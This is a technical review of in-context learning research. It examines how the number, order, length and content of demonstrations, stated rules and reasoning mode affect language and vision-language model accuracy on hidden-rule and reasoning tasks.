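A small average effect can hide large changes on individual prompts. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), shuffling twelve demonstrations left the model's average preference for the right label unchanged, but on half of the prompts it changed the odds in favour of that label by a factor of more than 2.7. The paper also identifies 24 components inside the model that suppress a preference for the latest label. With these disabled, the model preferred whichever label had come last. A model may therefore have a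 tendency to favour the latest label even when this does not show in its average accuracy.

Adding examples can make their order matter more. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) measured how much accuracy varied over five random orders of the same examples. On tasks that needed no reasoning, the variation was low, in line with earlier findings that it shrinks as the prompt grows. But on reasoning tasks, where the examples included written reasoning, the variation increased with more examples. If such a task is tested with only one order, accuracy could therefore rise or fall by chance as examples are added, even in the longest prompts.

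### Matching objects or matching relations

In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models pick up a surface rule or a relational rule. They showed the models two sample images with the same made-up name, such as "XXX". In one trial, each sample contained three shapes in the order small, large, small. The model then had to choose which of two new images was also an XXX. The relational match had the same pattern of sizes but new objects, while the object match reused objects from the samples but broke the pattern.

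The 729 trials used patterns involving colour, size or both. The researchers presented each trial twice, swapping the order of the two candidate images, so a model that always chose the first image would make the relational choice 50% of the time. The table shows how often the open-weight models made that choice when they answered directly.

| Family | Relational choices (%), from smallest to largest model |
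|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 26, 74, 100, 100 |
| Qwen3.5 | 50, 47, 77, 89, 86 |
| InternVL3 | 50, 50, 29, 54, 100 |

Larger models generally made more relational choices, but the InternVL3 models did not improve steadily with size. The two smallest had no consistent preference, the next one mostly chose the familiar objects, and the largest always chose the relation. If we count the relational match as correct, accuracy fell to 29%, well below the 50% expected by chance, before it rose to 100%. A score that far below chance shows that the model was consistently using the wrong rule rather than guessing.

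Among closed models, GPT-5.4-mini made the relational choice 32% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 42.5%. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made it every time. Minegishi and colleagues then tested these three models on a different relation, equality of number. Two samples might show three red squares and three blue triangles, and the model had to choose between three green circles and five red squares. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the matching number 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 93% and GPT-5.4 82.5%. The scores don't show whether GPT-5.4 miscounted or chose the red squares because red squares had appeared in a sample.

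The same model can compare images both by their objects and by the relation between those objects. In Qwen3.5-4B and 9B, early layers represented images with the same objects as similar, and later layers did so for images with the same relation. The smallest Qwen3.5 model never developed this similarity by relation. In Gemma 4 26B, disabling three attention heads reduced relational choices from 100% to 50% on 60 direct answers, so the model depended on those heads to choose by relation.

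In Minegishi and colleagues' test, Gemma 4 31B always chose the relational match, so a general preference for familiar objects cannot explain why it was close to chance on TwinICL's pictures of neighbouring shapes. Their test is easier than TwinICL because the relation covers the whole image and the model only has to choose between two candidates.

Every trial in the main test had two samples, so the study cannot show whether more samples would lead models towards the relation. When the researchers increased the number of objects in each image from 2 to 20, the share of relational choices rose from 53% to 80% for Gemma 4 E4B and from 10% to 83% for InternVL3-14B. The extra objects made the pattern more prominent without adding demonstrations. A few clearer examples might therefore help a model more than many in which the relation is hard to pick out.

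### Reasonable guesses or failures?

One objection is that these preferences are reasonable guesses about what an experimenter means. Words often name kinds of object, so a learner who hears a new word for two images may sensibly look for the same objects elsewhere. Young children also match objects at first, and shift towards matching relations as they grow up. Minegishi and colleagues therefore report the relational choice as a bias rather than as a measure of accuracy. It is equally natural to ask which of two numbers is larger, and a user who labels film reviews is more likely to care about their sentiment than their punctuation.

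This objection is strong when both rules fit the examples, because an experimenter who counts the model's answer as an error is then measuring a disagreement about what the examples mean. Nothing in GPT-4's prompt ruled out copying the first digit, and two sample images are not enough to establish what "XXX" means. Even alternating between Baz and Rud fit every label in the prompt, although few users would want a model to ignore the numbers.

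It is weaker when the examples contradict the favoured rule. In the task with the line at 30°, comparing the numbers gives the wrong label for about one random pair in nine, so a prompt with 400 examples should contain around 40 exceptions. Llama-3-8B moved away from the comparison but remained biased towards it. This small failure to learn from the evidence affected accuracy only slightly.

On the neighbour task, a rule about the wrong pair would typically fail on about eight of 16 examples, so a model that still followed one would not be making a reasonable guess. We don't know whether any of the models did this, because consistently following such a rule scores 50%, the same as guessing at random. A researcher could tell the difference by checking how many of the individual answers each of the 42 rules predicted, along with rules about single shapes and about the order of the labels.

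The experimenter could also choose examples that contradict the suspected rule. In the 30° task, drawing every example from the region where comparing the numbers gives the wrong label would provide about nine times as many exceptions as the same number of random examples. A few ordinary examples would still be necessary, because otherwise the reversed comparison would fit every example. If the model had been following the comparison, its accuracy should improve faster than with random examples. If it had been guessing, the change should make much less difference.

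## The cost of a longer prompt

Each added demonstration gives the model more information but also makes the prompt longer. If a longer prompt is harder for the model to use, that difficulty could cancel the benefit of the added information. Accuracy would then stay flat even though the model was learning from the demonstrations.

Write A(k, L) for accuracy with k demonstrations in a prompt of L tokens. An ordinary shot curve changes both at once, from k₁ and L₁ to k₂ and L₂, and the change in accuracy has two parts:

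A(k₂, L₂) − A(k₁, L₁) = [A(k₂, L₂) − A(k₁, L₂)] + [A(k₁, L₂) − A(k₁, L₁)].

The first bracket is the effect of the extra demonstrations at a fixed length, and the second is the effect of length alone. To separate them, the experimenter has to measure A(k₁, L₂), the accuracy with fewer demonstrations in a prompt padded to the longer length.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL 32B on counting the legs of animals in pictures, some of which showed an unusual number. The model scored 32.1% with no examples, 54.4% with 16, and 28.4% with 16 examples whose pictures were blank. The content of the pictures therefore added 26.0 points and the longer prompt took away 3.7, for a net gain of 22.3. On naming colours and shapes, the blank examples lowered the score by 4.1 and 4.9 points. Those examples still had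 answers attached, which could also mislead the model, so the longer prompt alone may lower scores by less.

### Choosing the padding

Random text of equal length contains no evidence about the task, but it may confuse a model. Inputs without their outputs look more natural, but they still show what kind of input the task uses.

Shuffling the examples' labels keeps the prompt's length and words the same but adds false evidence. With 32 examples whose labels Wang and colleagues had shuffled, Qwen3-VL 235B fell from its zero-shot score of 81.1% to 57.5%. Most of that fall probably comes from learning the wrong pairings, not from the added length. The 2-billion-parameter version went from 63.7% to 63.4%, so it apparently did not use the labels, and the 32 extra pictures barely lowered its accuracy.

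Repeating an example, as Yan and colleagues did with hidden functions, makes a prompt longer without adding evidence. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) started with a prompt containing one closely matched example and lengthened it by repeating that example or adding unrelated ones. The longer prompts did worse than the original.

Shortening a prompt can also remove evidence the model needs. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) compared two ways of shortening long documents. Cutting out the middle lowered scores on tests such as BABILong, where the answer depends on facts scattered through a long text. Removing only irrelevant text until a quarter of the document remained raised the score of Claude Haiku, a small model, from 0.196 to 0.279.

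### Ten models with and without demonstrations

*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) is the most direct study of prompt length and demonstrations in text. It tested 12 open-weight models on two tasks in Ukrainian, sorting 204 news texts into seven topics and predicting which of seven outcomes a court reached in 196 cases. Ten models gave valid answers. Demonstrations raised their accuracy by an average of 24 points on the news texts but only 3.4 points on the court cases.

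Ovcharov then measured how much the demonstrations changed each model's internal state just before it answered. The measure was the cosine distance, 1 − cos(h₁, h₂), between the state vector from the zero-shot prompt and the one from the few-shot prompt, which was five to eight times as long. This distance is zero when the vectors point in the same direction. Ovcharov then replaced the demonstrations with random text of the same length to find the part of the shift due to length, and subtracted it from the total to get the part due to content. These are the results for five of the models, with accuracy gains in percentage points.

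| Model | Gain, news | Gain, court cases | Total shift | Length part | Content part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 8B | +23.5 | +3.1 | 0.610 | 0.087 | 0.523 |
| Mistral 7B | +47.5 | +5.1 | 0.451 | 0.205 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3 14B | +35.0 | −0.5 | 0.201 | 0.033 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +2.5 | +4.6 | 0.109 | 0.014 | 0.096 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.5 | −1.0 | 0.319 | 0.252 | 0.067 |

Models with a larger content part tended to gain more from demonstrations on the news task, although one might expect a model to do worse the more the demonstrations disturb its internal state. The rank correlation across the ten models was 0.65 (p = 0.043) on the news task and 0.59 (p = 0.074) on the court cases. Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest content part, with length accounting for 79% of its shift, and was the only model to do worse with demonstrations on both tasks.

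The correlation depends on three models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen3 32B, which had the smallest content parts and also gained least. Among the seven models that gained more than 20 points on the news, it is close to zero. Removing Llama alone lowers it to about 0.51. Ovcharov reports that it weakens to 0.50 without Granite, but by the published figures it rises to about 0.86, because Granite combines by far the largest content part with only a middling gain.

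Length also mattered less than the paper's summary suggests. The summary attributes 40% to 79% of the shift to length, but only three of the 12 models in the paper's table reach 40%. The subtraction is a rough method, since random text may push the model's internal state in a different direction from real demonstrations, and distances in different directions can't simply be subtracted.

To test whether the demonstrations were lowering Llama's accuracy, Ovcharov blocked attention to them from the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Accuracy rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, slightly above the zero-shot score of 58.3%. The prompt was still the same length, so this result suggests that the content of the demonstrations lowered accuracy, rather than the length of the prompt.

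However, the differences are small, with 114, 121 and 119 right answers on 204 texts. By McNemar's test, a net gain of seven would be significant only if fewer than 13 answers had changed in total. The block also did not cover the query's other tokens, so information from the demonstrations could still reach the answer through them. Llama was the only model in this test and the only one run in a compressed 4-bit form, so the harm might come from the compression.

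The difference between 24 and 3.4 points does not show that demonstrations help less on abstract tasks. Both tasks have seven categories, but the court demonstrations contained only the first 300 characters of documents that typically run to 5,000 or more, so they may often have left out the facts that decided the case. Part of the gain on news probably comes from learning the labels, since Mistral 7B scored 6.9% with no demonstrations, below the 14% expected from guessing. The study also compares no demonstrations with only one fixed few-shot prompt, so it cannot show how accuracy changes as more demonstrations are added.

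### Do more examples draw attention away from the query?

An earlier explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the tokens it has read. In *Focused Large Language Models are Stable Many-Shot Learners*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out that the query and the demonstrations compete for a fixed total. At each attention head, the output while the model writes its answer is

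(1 − λ) × (contribution of the query) + λ × (contribution of the demonstrations), with λ = D / (D + Q).

D is the sum of e raised to the power of each demonstration token's attention score, and Q is the same sum over the query's tokens. Adding demonstrations increases D, which reduces the query's share of the attention. If every token had the same score, a query that followed 16 demonstrations of its own length would receive 1/17 of the attention, or about 6%. A trained model can give the query's tokens much higher scores than the demonstrations' tokens, so the formula alone doesn't show that adding demonstrations must reduce accuracy.

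Yuan and colleagues tested the idea on LongChat-7B, a small model from 2023, using the task of counting the letter A in five candidate words. Attention to each token of the query fell as the number of demonstrations grew. They then kept 100 demonstrations and added blank spaces after each one. Attention to the query fell further, and so did accuracy.

They also proposed a remedy that ignores the least relevant tokens and processes the demonstrations in batches. It raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across three models and five tasks. The gain was 4.8 points for LongChat-7B but only 2.0 for Llama-3-8B, the strongest of the three. Without the remedy, using the best number of demonstrations instead of as many as would fit gained only about 0.9 points, so the net loss from having too many demonstrations was small on these tasks.

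Two later studies disagree about whether length alone reduces accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between a problem and its question. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%. Accuracy also dropped when the filler was blank space, and even when the model was prevented from attending to the filler but the filler still took up positions in the prompt. The size of the drop depended on the model and the task. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics but only 1 point on the multiple-choice problems.

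Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, asked small models to find one fact, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", in a long text. With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B still answered correctly at least 96% of the time. When the filler was instead made of statements in the same format as the fact, accuracy was 11% to 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Almost all of the drop came from statements that gave the river a different code. Hiding the neutral filler using Du and colleagues' method lowered accuracy by 46 points, although the same filler did no harm when visible. Liu concludes that hiding tokens is a poor way to measure the effect of length, because it leaves a long gap unlike any the model was trained on.

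Padding a prompt with blank space has a similar flaw. On multiple-choice questions, the same Qwen model scored 59.1% with no padding, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of blank space. The blank spaces that Yuan and colleagues added to LongChat's prompts may therefore have lowered its accuracy in ways that ordinary demonstrations of the same length would not.

Demonstrations also differ from neutral filler because they share the query's format. In Liu's shorter tests, up to about 2,000 tokens, statements that shared only the format did little damage. A demonstration that closely resembles the query but has a different answer is more like a competing code for the river. In one example from *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, replacing random demonstrations with similar ones reduced accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%, and in some failures the model answered a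 demonstration instead of the query. Such near matches almost never occur by chance among 16 rows of seven shapes.

### Other reasons for a plateau

Fioravanti, Zavatteri and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning*, tested Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek models on arithmetic with addition before multiplication, so that 3 + 2 × 4 equals 20. Accuracy levelled off at about 10 examples and in most cases declined beyond 50. The researchers consider the longer prompt a likely reason, but they did not control for length.

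The plateau may also have occurred because the prompt already stated the rule and each example showed the steps of the calculation, which left little to learn from an eleventh example. More examples cannot do much for a model that can apply the rule but makes mistakes in long calculations. Ten examples raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy from 63.5% to 90.5% on expressions with one level of brackets, but left it at about 14% on those with three.

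The choice of examples could matter more than the length of the prompt. On the easiest expressions, the accuracy of DeepSeek's reasoning model fell from 95.5% with no examples to 80.5% with ten random ones. It was 94.0% with ten examples that the researchers chose because the model had got them wrong. Both sets came from the same kind of expression, so the prompts must have been about equally long.

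*On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) has the best comparison between prompts of equal length. The models had to translate each group of three DNA letters into an amino acid, using an invented code that they could learn only from the examples. One prompt had 64 examples of 100 letters each, and the other had 4 examples of 1,600 letters each.

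| Model | 64 short examples | 4 long examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 31.2% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.1% | 24.5% |

Both prompts contain 6,400 letters, or about 2,100 groups of three, so they provide roughly the same amount of evidence about the code. The evidence is easier to use in short examples, because a model has to count at most 33 places to find which amino acid belongs to a given group, compared with up to 533 in a long example. If the queries were also longer in the condition with long examples, they would have been harder, which could explain part of the gap.

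So for the same total length, a model can learn more from many short examples than from a few long ones. But more examples do not always help. When Lin and colleagues added examples of a transformation rule, such as reversing the sequence, accuracy stayed roughly level for all three models, though it was much higher on shorter sequences.

### How much of a flat relational curve length can explain

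Prompt length can explain very little of the failure on neighbouring shapes. A text prompt with 16 demonstrations and a query contains 119 shape names and 16 labels, about 500 tokens in all. Du and colleagues added thousands of tokens to produce their losses, and Liu found that neutral text several times as long as this prompt hardly reduced performance.

Models also did well on some TwinICL prompts that are longer than the neighbour prompt. All six did well on the prompt for finding the most frequent of 11 shapes, which has 203 shape names, counting the answers. Qwen3.5-27B also did well on the prompt for reversing seven shapes, which has 231, almost twice as many as the neighbour prompt. Since 16 balanced examples are normally enough to identify the neighbour rule, length would have to lower most models' scores by nearly 50 points to explain their results, even though they did well on a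 longer prompt.

Length is a better explanation when prompts approach the limit of what a model can process. It probably contributed to T5Gemma's decline on grid puzzles and to Llama-2-7B's collapse on arithmetic with hundreds of examples. But models can still learn a relation from a long prompt. In the graph-tracking study, accuracy rose as Matsutani and colleagues added 32 solved problems, which together contained more than 1,500 fruit names.

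Extra rows might still reduce accuracy more when the model has to compare two particular shapes than when it has to count. Padding the neighbour prompt could not show this, because a model that scores 50% is already at chance. The experimenter would first have to raise accuracy above chance, for instance by stating the rule, and then add unlabelled rows. When Xue and colleagues did this in text on five other tasks, 16 unlabelled rows left GPT-5.4 at 100% and lowered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B only from 97.6% to 97.0%.

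## What changes when the model reasons first or is told the rule

When a model fails a hidden-rule task, stating the rule in the prompt can show whether it had trouble finding the rule or applying it.

Xue and colleagues ran this test on GPT-5.4 and the open-weight Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, using five of TwinICL's 38 tasks. The models had to name the most frequent shape among 11, merge neighbouring duplicates in a row of seven, reverse a row of seven, rotate a row of seven left by two (moving the first two shapes to the end), or name the second of five shapes. Both models answered 100 queries per task without reasoning.

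With 16 text examples and no stated rule, GPT-5.4 scored 13% on rotation and 27% on naming the second shape. When the prompt stated the rule, it scored 100% on both, even with no examples. GPT-5.4 could therefore apply both rules but usually failed to infer them from the examples.

The table gives average accuracy over the five tasks, in per cent.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4, text | GPT-5.4, images | Qwen3.5, text | Qwen3.5, images |
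|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 100 | 81.0 | 97.6 | 45.4 |
| Rule and 16 inputs without outputs | 100 | 65.8 | 97.0 | 54.6 |
| Rule and 16 full examples | 100 | 93.2 | 97.8 | 70.4 |
| 16 full examples, no rule | 67.8 | 59.4 | 64.8 | 38.2 |

Removing the rule from a prompt with 16 examples lowered accuracy by 32 to 34 points in every column. Error rates with the rule included varied much more, from 0% for GPT-5.4 with text to 30% for Qwen3.5 with images. On average, pictures mainly made the rules in these tasks harder to apply. One exception was that GPT-5.4 reversed pictured rows more accurately without the stated rule (96%) than with it (88%).

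Examples can also help a model apply a rule it already has. Sixteen unlabelled pictures lowered GPT-5.4's average from 81.0% to 65.8%, but adding the output for each picture raised it to 93.2%. With text, GPT-5.4 had no room to improve.

### Looking for a rule

Xue and colleagues also tried two ways of helping the models without telling them the rule. They either instructed the models to learn the task from the demonstrations and reply with only the answer, or used each model's reasoning mode. These are the accuracies with 16 text examples, in per cent.

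| Model and setting | Most frequent | Merge | Reverse | Rotate | Second of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, examples only | 100 | 99 | 100 | 13 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4, instruction | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 96 | 52 | 65 | 72 | 69 |
| GPT-5.4, both | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5, examples only | 96 | 54 | 95 | 28 | 51 |
| Qwen3.5, instruction | 95 | 51 | 97 | 26 | 60 |
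| Qwen3.5, reasoning | 99 | 97 | 96 | 97 | 83 |
| Qwen3.5, both | 99 | 94 | 87 | 96 | 97 |

The instruction alone raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on rotation from 13% to 100%. The instruction did not mention rotation, and the model wrote no intermediate steps, so it must already have been able to work out the rule from the examples. When the task was to name the second shape, the instruction alone left GPT-5.4 at 21%, about chance level. It reached 100% only with both the instruction and time to reason.

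Reasoning without the instruction lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on merging from 99% to 52% and on reversing from 100% to 65%. The model could probably still work out the rules, because it scored 97% or more on all five tasks when it reasoned over pictures of the same examples. Without the instruction, which asked for the answer alone, it may have given the wrong kind of reply to the text prompt, and the scorer counts any extra words as an error. Xue and colleagues did not test the cause.

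The instruction barely changed Qwen3.5's accuracy, while reasoning raised its average from 64.8% to 94.4%. With images, reasoning alone lowered its accuracy from 38.2% to 26.6%. A model that misreads the shapes reasons about the wrong examples, and Qwen3.5 reached 97.0% only with reasoning, the instruction and a correct caption for every picture.

Comparisons between the two models need care because only Qwen3.5 received its examples as separate turns of a conversation, which may already suggest that each reply should follow the same pattern. Each result also comes from a single random selection of examples. The differences of 50 points or more are far too large to be chance variation among the queries, but another selection could change some of them.

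The neighbour-matching tasks were not among the five. Both models could pick out a shape by its position and merge matching neighbours when told to. The neighbour question needs little more than those two abilities and a label, so the models would probably answer it correctly if the prompt stated the rule, but no one has tested this.

### How written reasoning could find a rule

When a model answers directly, it has to find the rule and apply it before it produces the first word. Writing lets it propose a rule, check it against the examples and discard it if it fails. These are the first four rows of shapes from the start, labelled by whether the third and fourth shapes match:

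```
heart, circle, square, square, heart, oval, heart → foo
triangle, triangle, oval, hexagon, circle, triangle, oval → bar
square, circle, heart, circle, oval, hexagon, circle → bar
oval, hexagon, triangle, triangle, hexagon, hexagon, square → foo
```

Suppose the model first proposes "foo if the first and last shapes match", which fits the first three rows. The fourth row starts with an oval and ends with a square, yet its label is foo, so the model drops the rule and tries another pair. Of the 42 rules that compare two places, only the right one fits all four rows. With balanced random examples, a wrong rule first fails, on average, at about the second example, so rejecting all 41 wrong rules would take roughly 80 checks, which a reasoning model can easily write out.

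The method works only if the model states its candidate rules accurately, and models are often bad at this. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, gave four open-weight models 100 or 200 labelled examples of a hidden rule. Each example had seven or eight attributes set to low, medium or high, and at most four of them affected the label. The models labelled new cases correctly 67% to 83% of the time. When they wrote the rule down, applying the written rule gave the correct label only 50% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to list nearly every attribute as relevant, although the examples were enough to identify the right ones. Asking the models to reason step by step or to revise their rules did not reliably help.

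These were models from 2024 and early 2025 without a reasoning mode, so current models may do better. Still, the result suggests that reasoning can backfire when a model commits to a poor written rule, because it then loses regularities that it could have used in a direct answer but failed to put into words. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) offers a similar explanation for why models solving International Linguistics Olympiad puzzles were often less accurate when made to refine their work repeatedly than when given the plain prompt.

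Liu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state rules of this kind. After training, it stated the right rule 96% of the time, up from 0%, but its accuracy at labelling new cases directly fell from 64% to 50%. When the training included both tasks, the model reached 97% on rules and 98% on labels. Stating a rule and using it are therefore separable skills, although training on rules alone may just have made the model worse at replying with a label.

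In *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026), models that stated more accurate rules for picture tasks also gave more accurate answers, possibly because stronger models are better at both. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) scores the two skills separately in text games where the player must learn from past episodes which weapon defeats which guardian. Every model it tested fell short of the human baseline.

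### When worked solutions lower accuracy

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, found that giving reasoning models examples with good reasoning can make them less accurate. They tested five open-weight reasoning models on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA's science questions. For each problem, they searched a collection of 114,000 solved problems for the most similar one and put it in the prompt with a full reasoning trace written by DeepSeek-R1.

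Every model did worse with these examples than with none, and accuracy fell further as more were added. On AIME, one example lowered accuracy by about 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, the losses were 1% to 5% with one example and 4% to 8% with three. Two of the models had learned to reason from R1's own traces, so an unfamiliar style cannot explain their losses. Length might be part of the cause, because reasoning traces are long and the comparison does not separate the effect of their length from that of their content.

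Wang, Liang and colleagues give two reasons for the harm. The model treats a similar-looking example as the same problem and copies its steps, and it fails to carry over the useful part of the method. In one case, the example listed all pairs of adjacent positions to rule them out. The new problem concerned 16 chairs and barred anyone from having neighbours on both sides, so the model should have ruled out runs of three, but it ruled out pairs.

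Their illustration of copying is less convincing. The example split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums near 18, and the new problem asked about numbers made from those digits that are divisible by 22. The model concluded that the digits in odd and even positions must each add up to 18, which the researchers count as a misapplied shortcut. But the conclusion is correct, though the model may have reached it by copying. Divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11, and the difference must be even because the digits total 36, so it is 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would require four different digits that add up to 7, but the smallest four add up to 10.

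The simplest remedy was to let the model reason with the example in view, then remove the example before it wrote the answer. This recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the model still did better with no example at all. A longer procedure, Insight-to-Solve, has the model compare the example with the new problem, write down which techniques carry over, and solve the new problem from those notes without seeing the example. Another version adds rounds of self-correction. On AIME, a 14-billion-weight model scored 50% with no example, 54% with Insight-to-Solve, and 60% with self-correction added.

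Those gains do not show that the examples themselves helped, because the procedure also gives the model several more passes at the problem. With self-correction and no examples, the same model reached 56.7%. Taking the most common of 32 independent answers, also without examples, gave 62%. This voting method slightly beat the full procedure on AIME for all three models compared.

### Tasks the model already understands

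An AIME problem is fully specified, so the model can attempt it without examples. A worked solution can only hint at a method, possibly a misleading one. In the rotation prompt, the examples are the only source of the rule, and a model that ignored them would almost never answer correctly. So the fact that reasoning traces do harm on AIME is no reason to expect the same from examples of an unknown task.

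*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) tested in-context examples when the prompt already stated the rule, so the examples could add no information about it. Fourteen models had to name the winner of a short football shoot-out from its commentary. Some of the rules were odd, such as a point for every miss. Adding three solved matches lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 81.8%.

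Part of that drop may have occurred because the researchers drew both the examples and the final question from the half of the questions that models had found harder. But this can hardly explain the results of the two reasoning models, which had answered all 1,400 questions correctly without examples. With three examples, their average accuracy fell to between 91% and 99%, depending on the rules. Albright and colleagues are unsure why.

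Worked solutions can help even on familiar kinds of problem. In a technical report on its own model, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex tested base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Longer worked solutions in the prompt generally raised their scores on MATH-500, a selection from the MATH problems. On harder problems, Yandex found that examples could limit how long a model reasoned, so it used none.

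### Current models in reasoning mode

Few studies from late 2026 vary the number of examples while frontier models reason. Some deliberately avoid doing so, including Matsutani and colleagues' graph-tracking test. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested two Gemma 4 models in reasoning mode on their visual tasks. Reasoning helped the small model but gave the 31-billion-parameter model no consistent gain.

*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) provides the most informative test. Models saw between 1 and 64 numbers scattered around a hidden mean, with a standard deviation of 60, and predicted the next one. The best method is to average the numbers, which gives a typical error of 60/√n after n examples, or 7.5 after 64. With reasoning mode on, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the ideal predictor at 64 examples, but two smaller models did not. Qwen3.5 9B stopped improving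 after about 32 examples, and gpt-oss-20b's error rose from 19.0 at 32 examples to 24.7 at 64 because it made mistakes when averaging long lists. More examples can therefore stop helping or increase the error in reasoning mode, even when the method is simple.

The researchers then added a sentence saying that the hidden mean itself came from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation 10. Such a sentence is as informative as 60²/10² = 36 examples, so the best estimate from n examples with average ȳ is

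(36m + nȳ) / (36 + n).

If m is 510 and four examples average 550, the estimate should be 514. Nguyen and colleagues measured how many extra examples each model would have needed to do as well without the sentence. GPT-6 Sol would have needed 10 when it answered without reasoning and 35 when it reasoned first. For Opus 4.6, the numbers were about 6 and 35. For an ideal predictor on the same problems, the number was 34.6.

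When GPT-6 Sol had the description but did not reason first, extra examples made it less accurate. Its typical error was 15.2 with one example, 16.3 with two and 18.4 with four. When it reasoned first, the error stayed near 9.5. Accuracy without reasoning probably fell because the model gave the few examples too much weight compared with the more precise description. The examples were accurate and the prompt was short, so neither bad data nor length can explain the decline.

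Nguyen and colleagues also ran a small experiment that, unlike averaging numbers, involves a hidden rule. The models sorted messages into two folders according to two of six properties, such as whether a message asked for a payment, and there were 60 possible rules. When the models reasoned and had already seen two sorted messages, a note that narrowed the 60 rules to two improved predictions as much as 9.9 more examples would have for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 9.5 for GPT-6 Sol. Without the note, each model would have needed about 12 sorted messages to do as well, so its predictions were still improving at around 12 examples. However, the prompt described what the possible rules had in common, and each rule concerned the properties of a single message rather than a relation between items.
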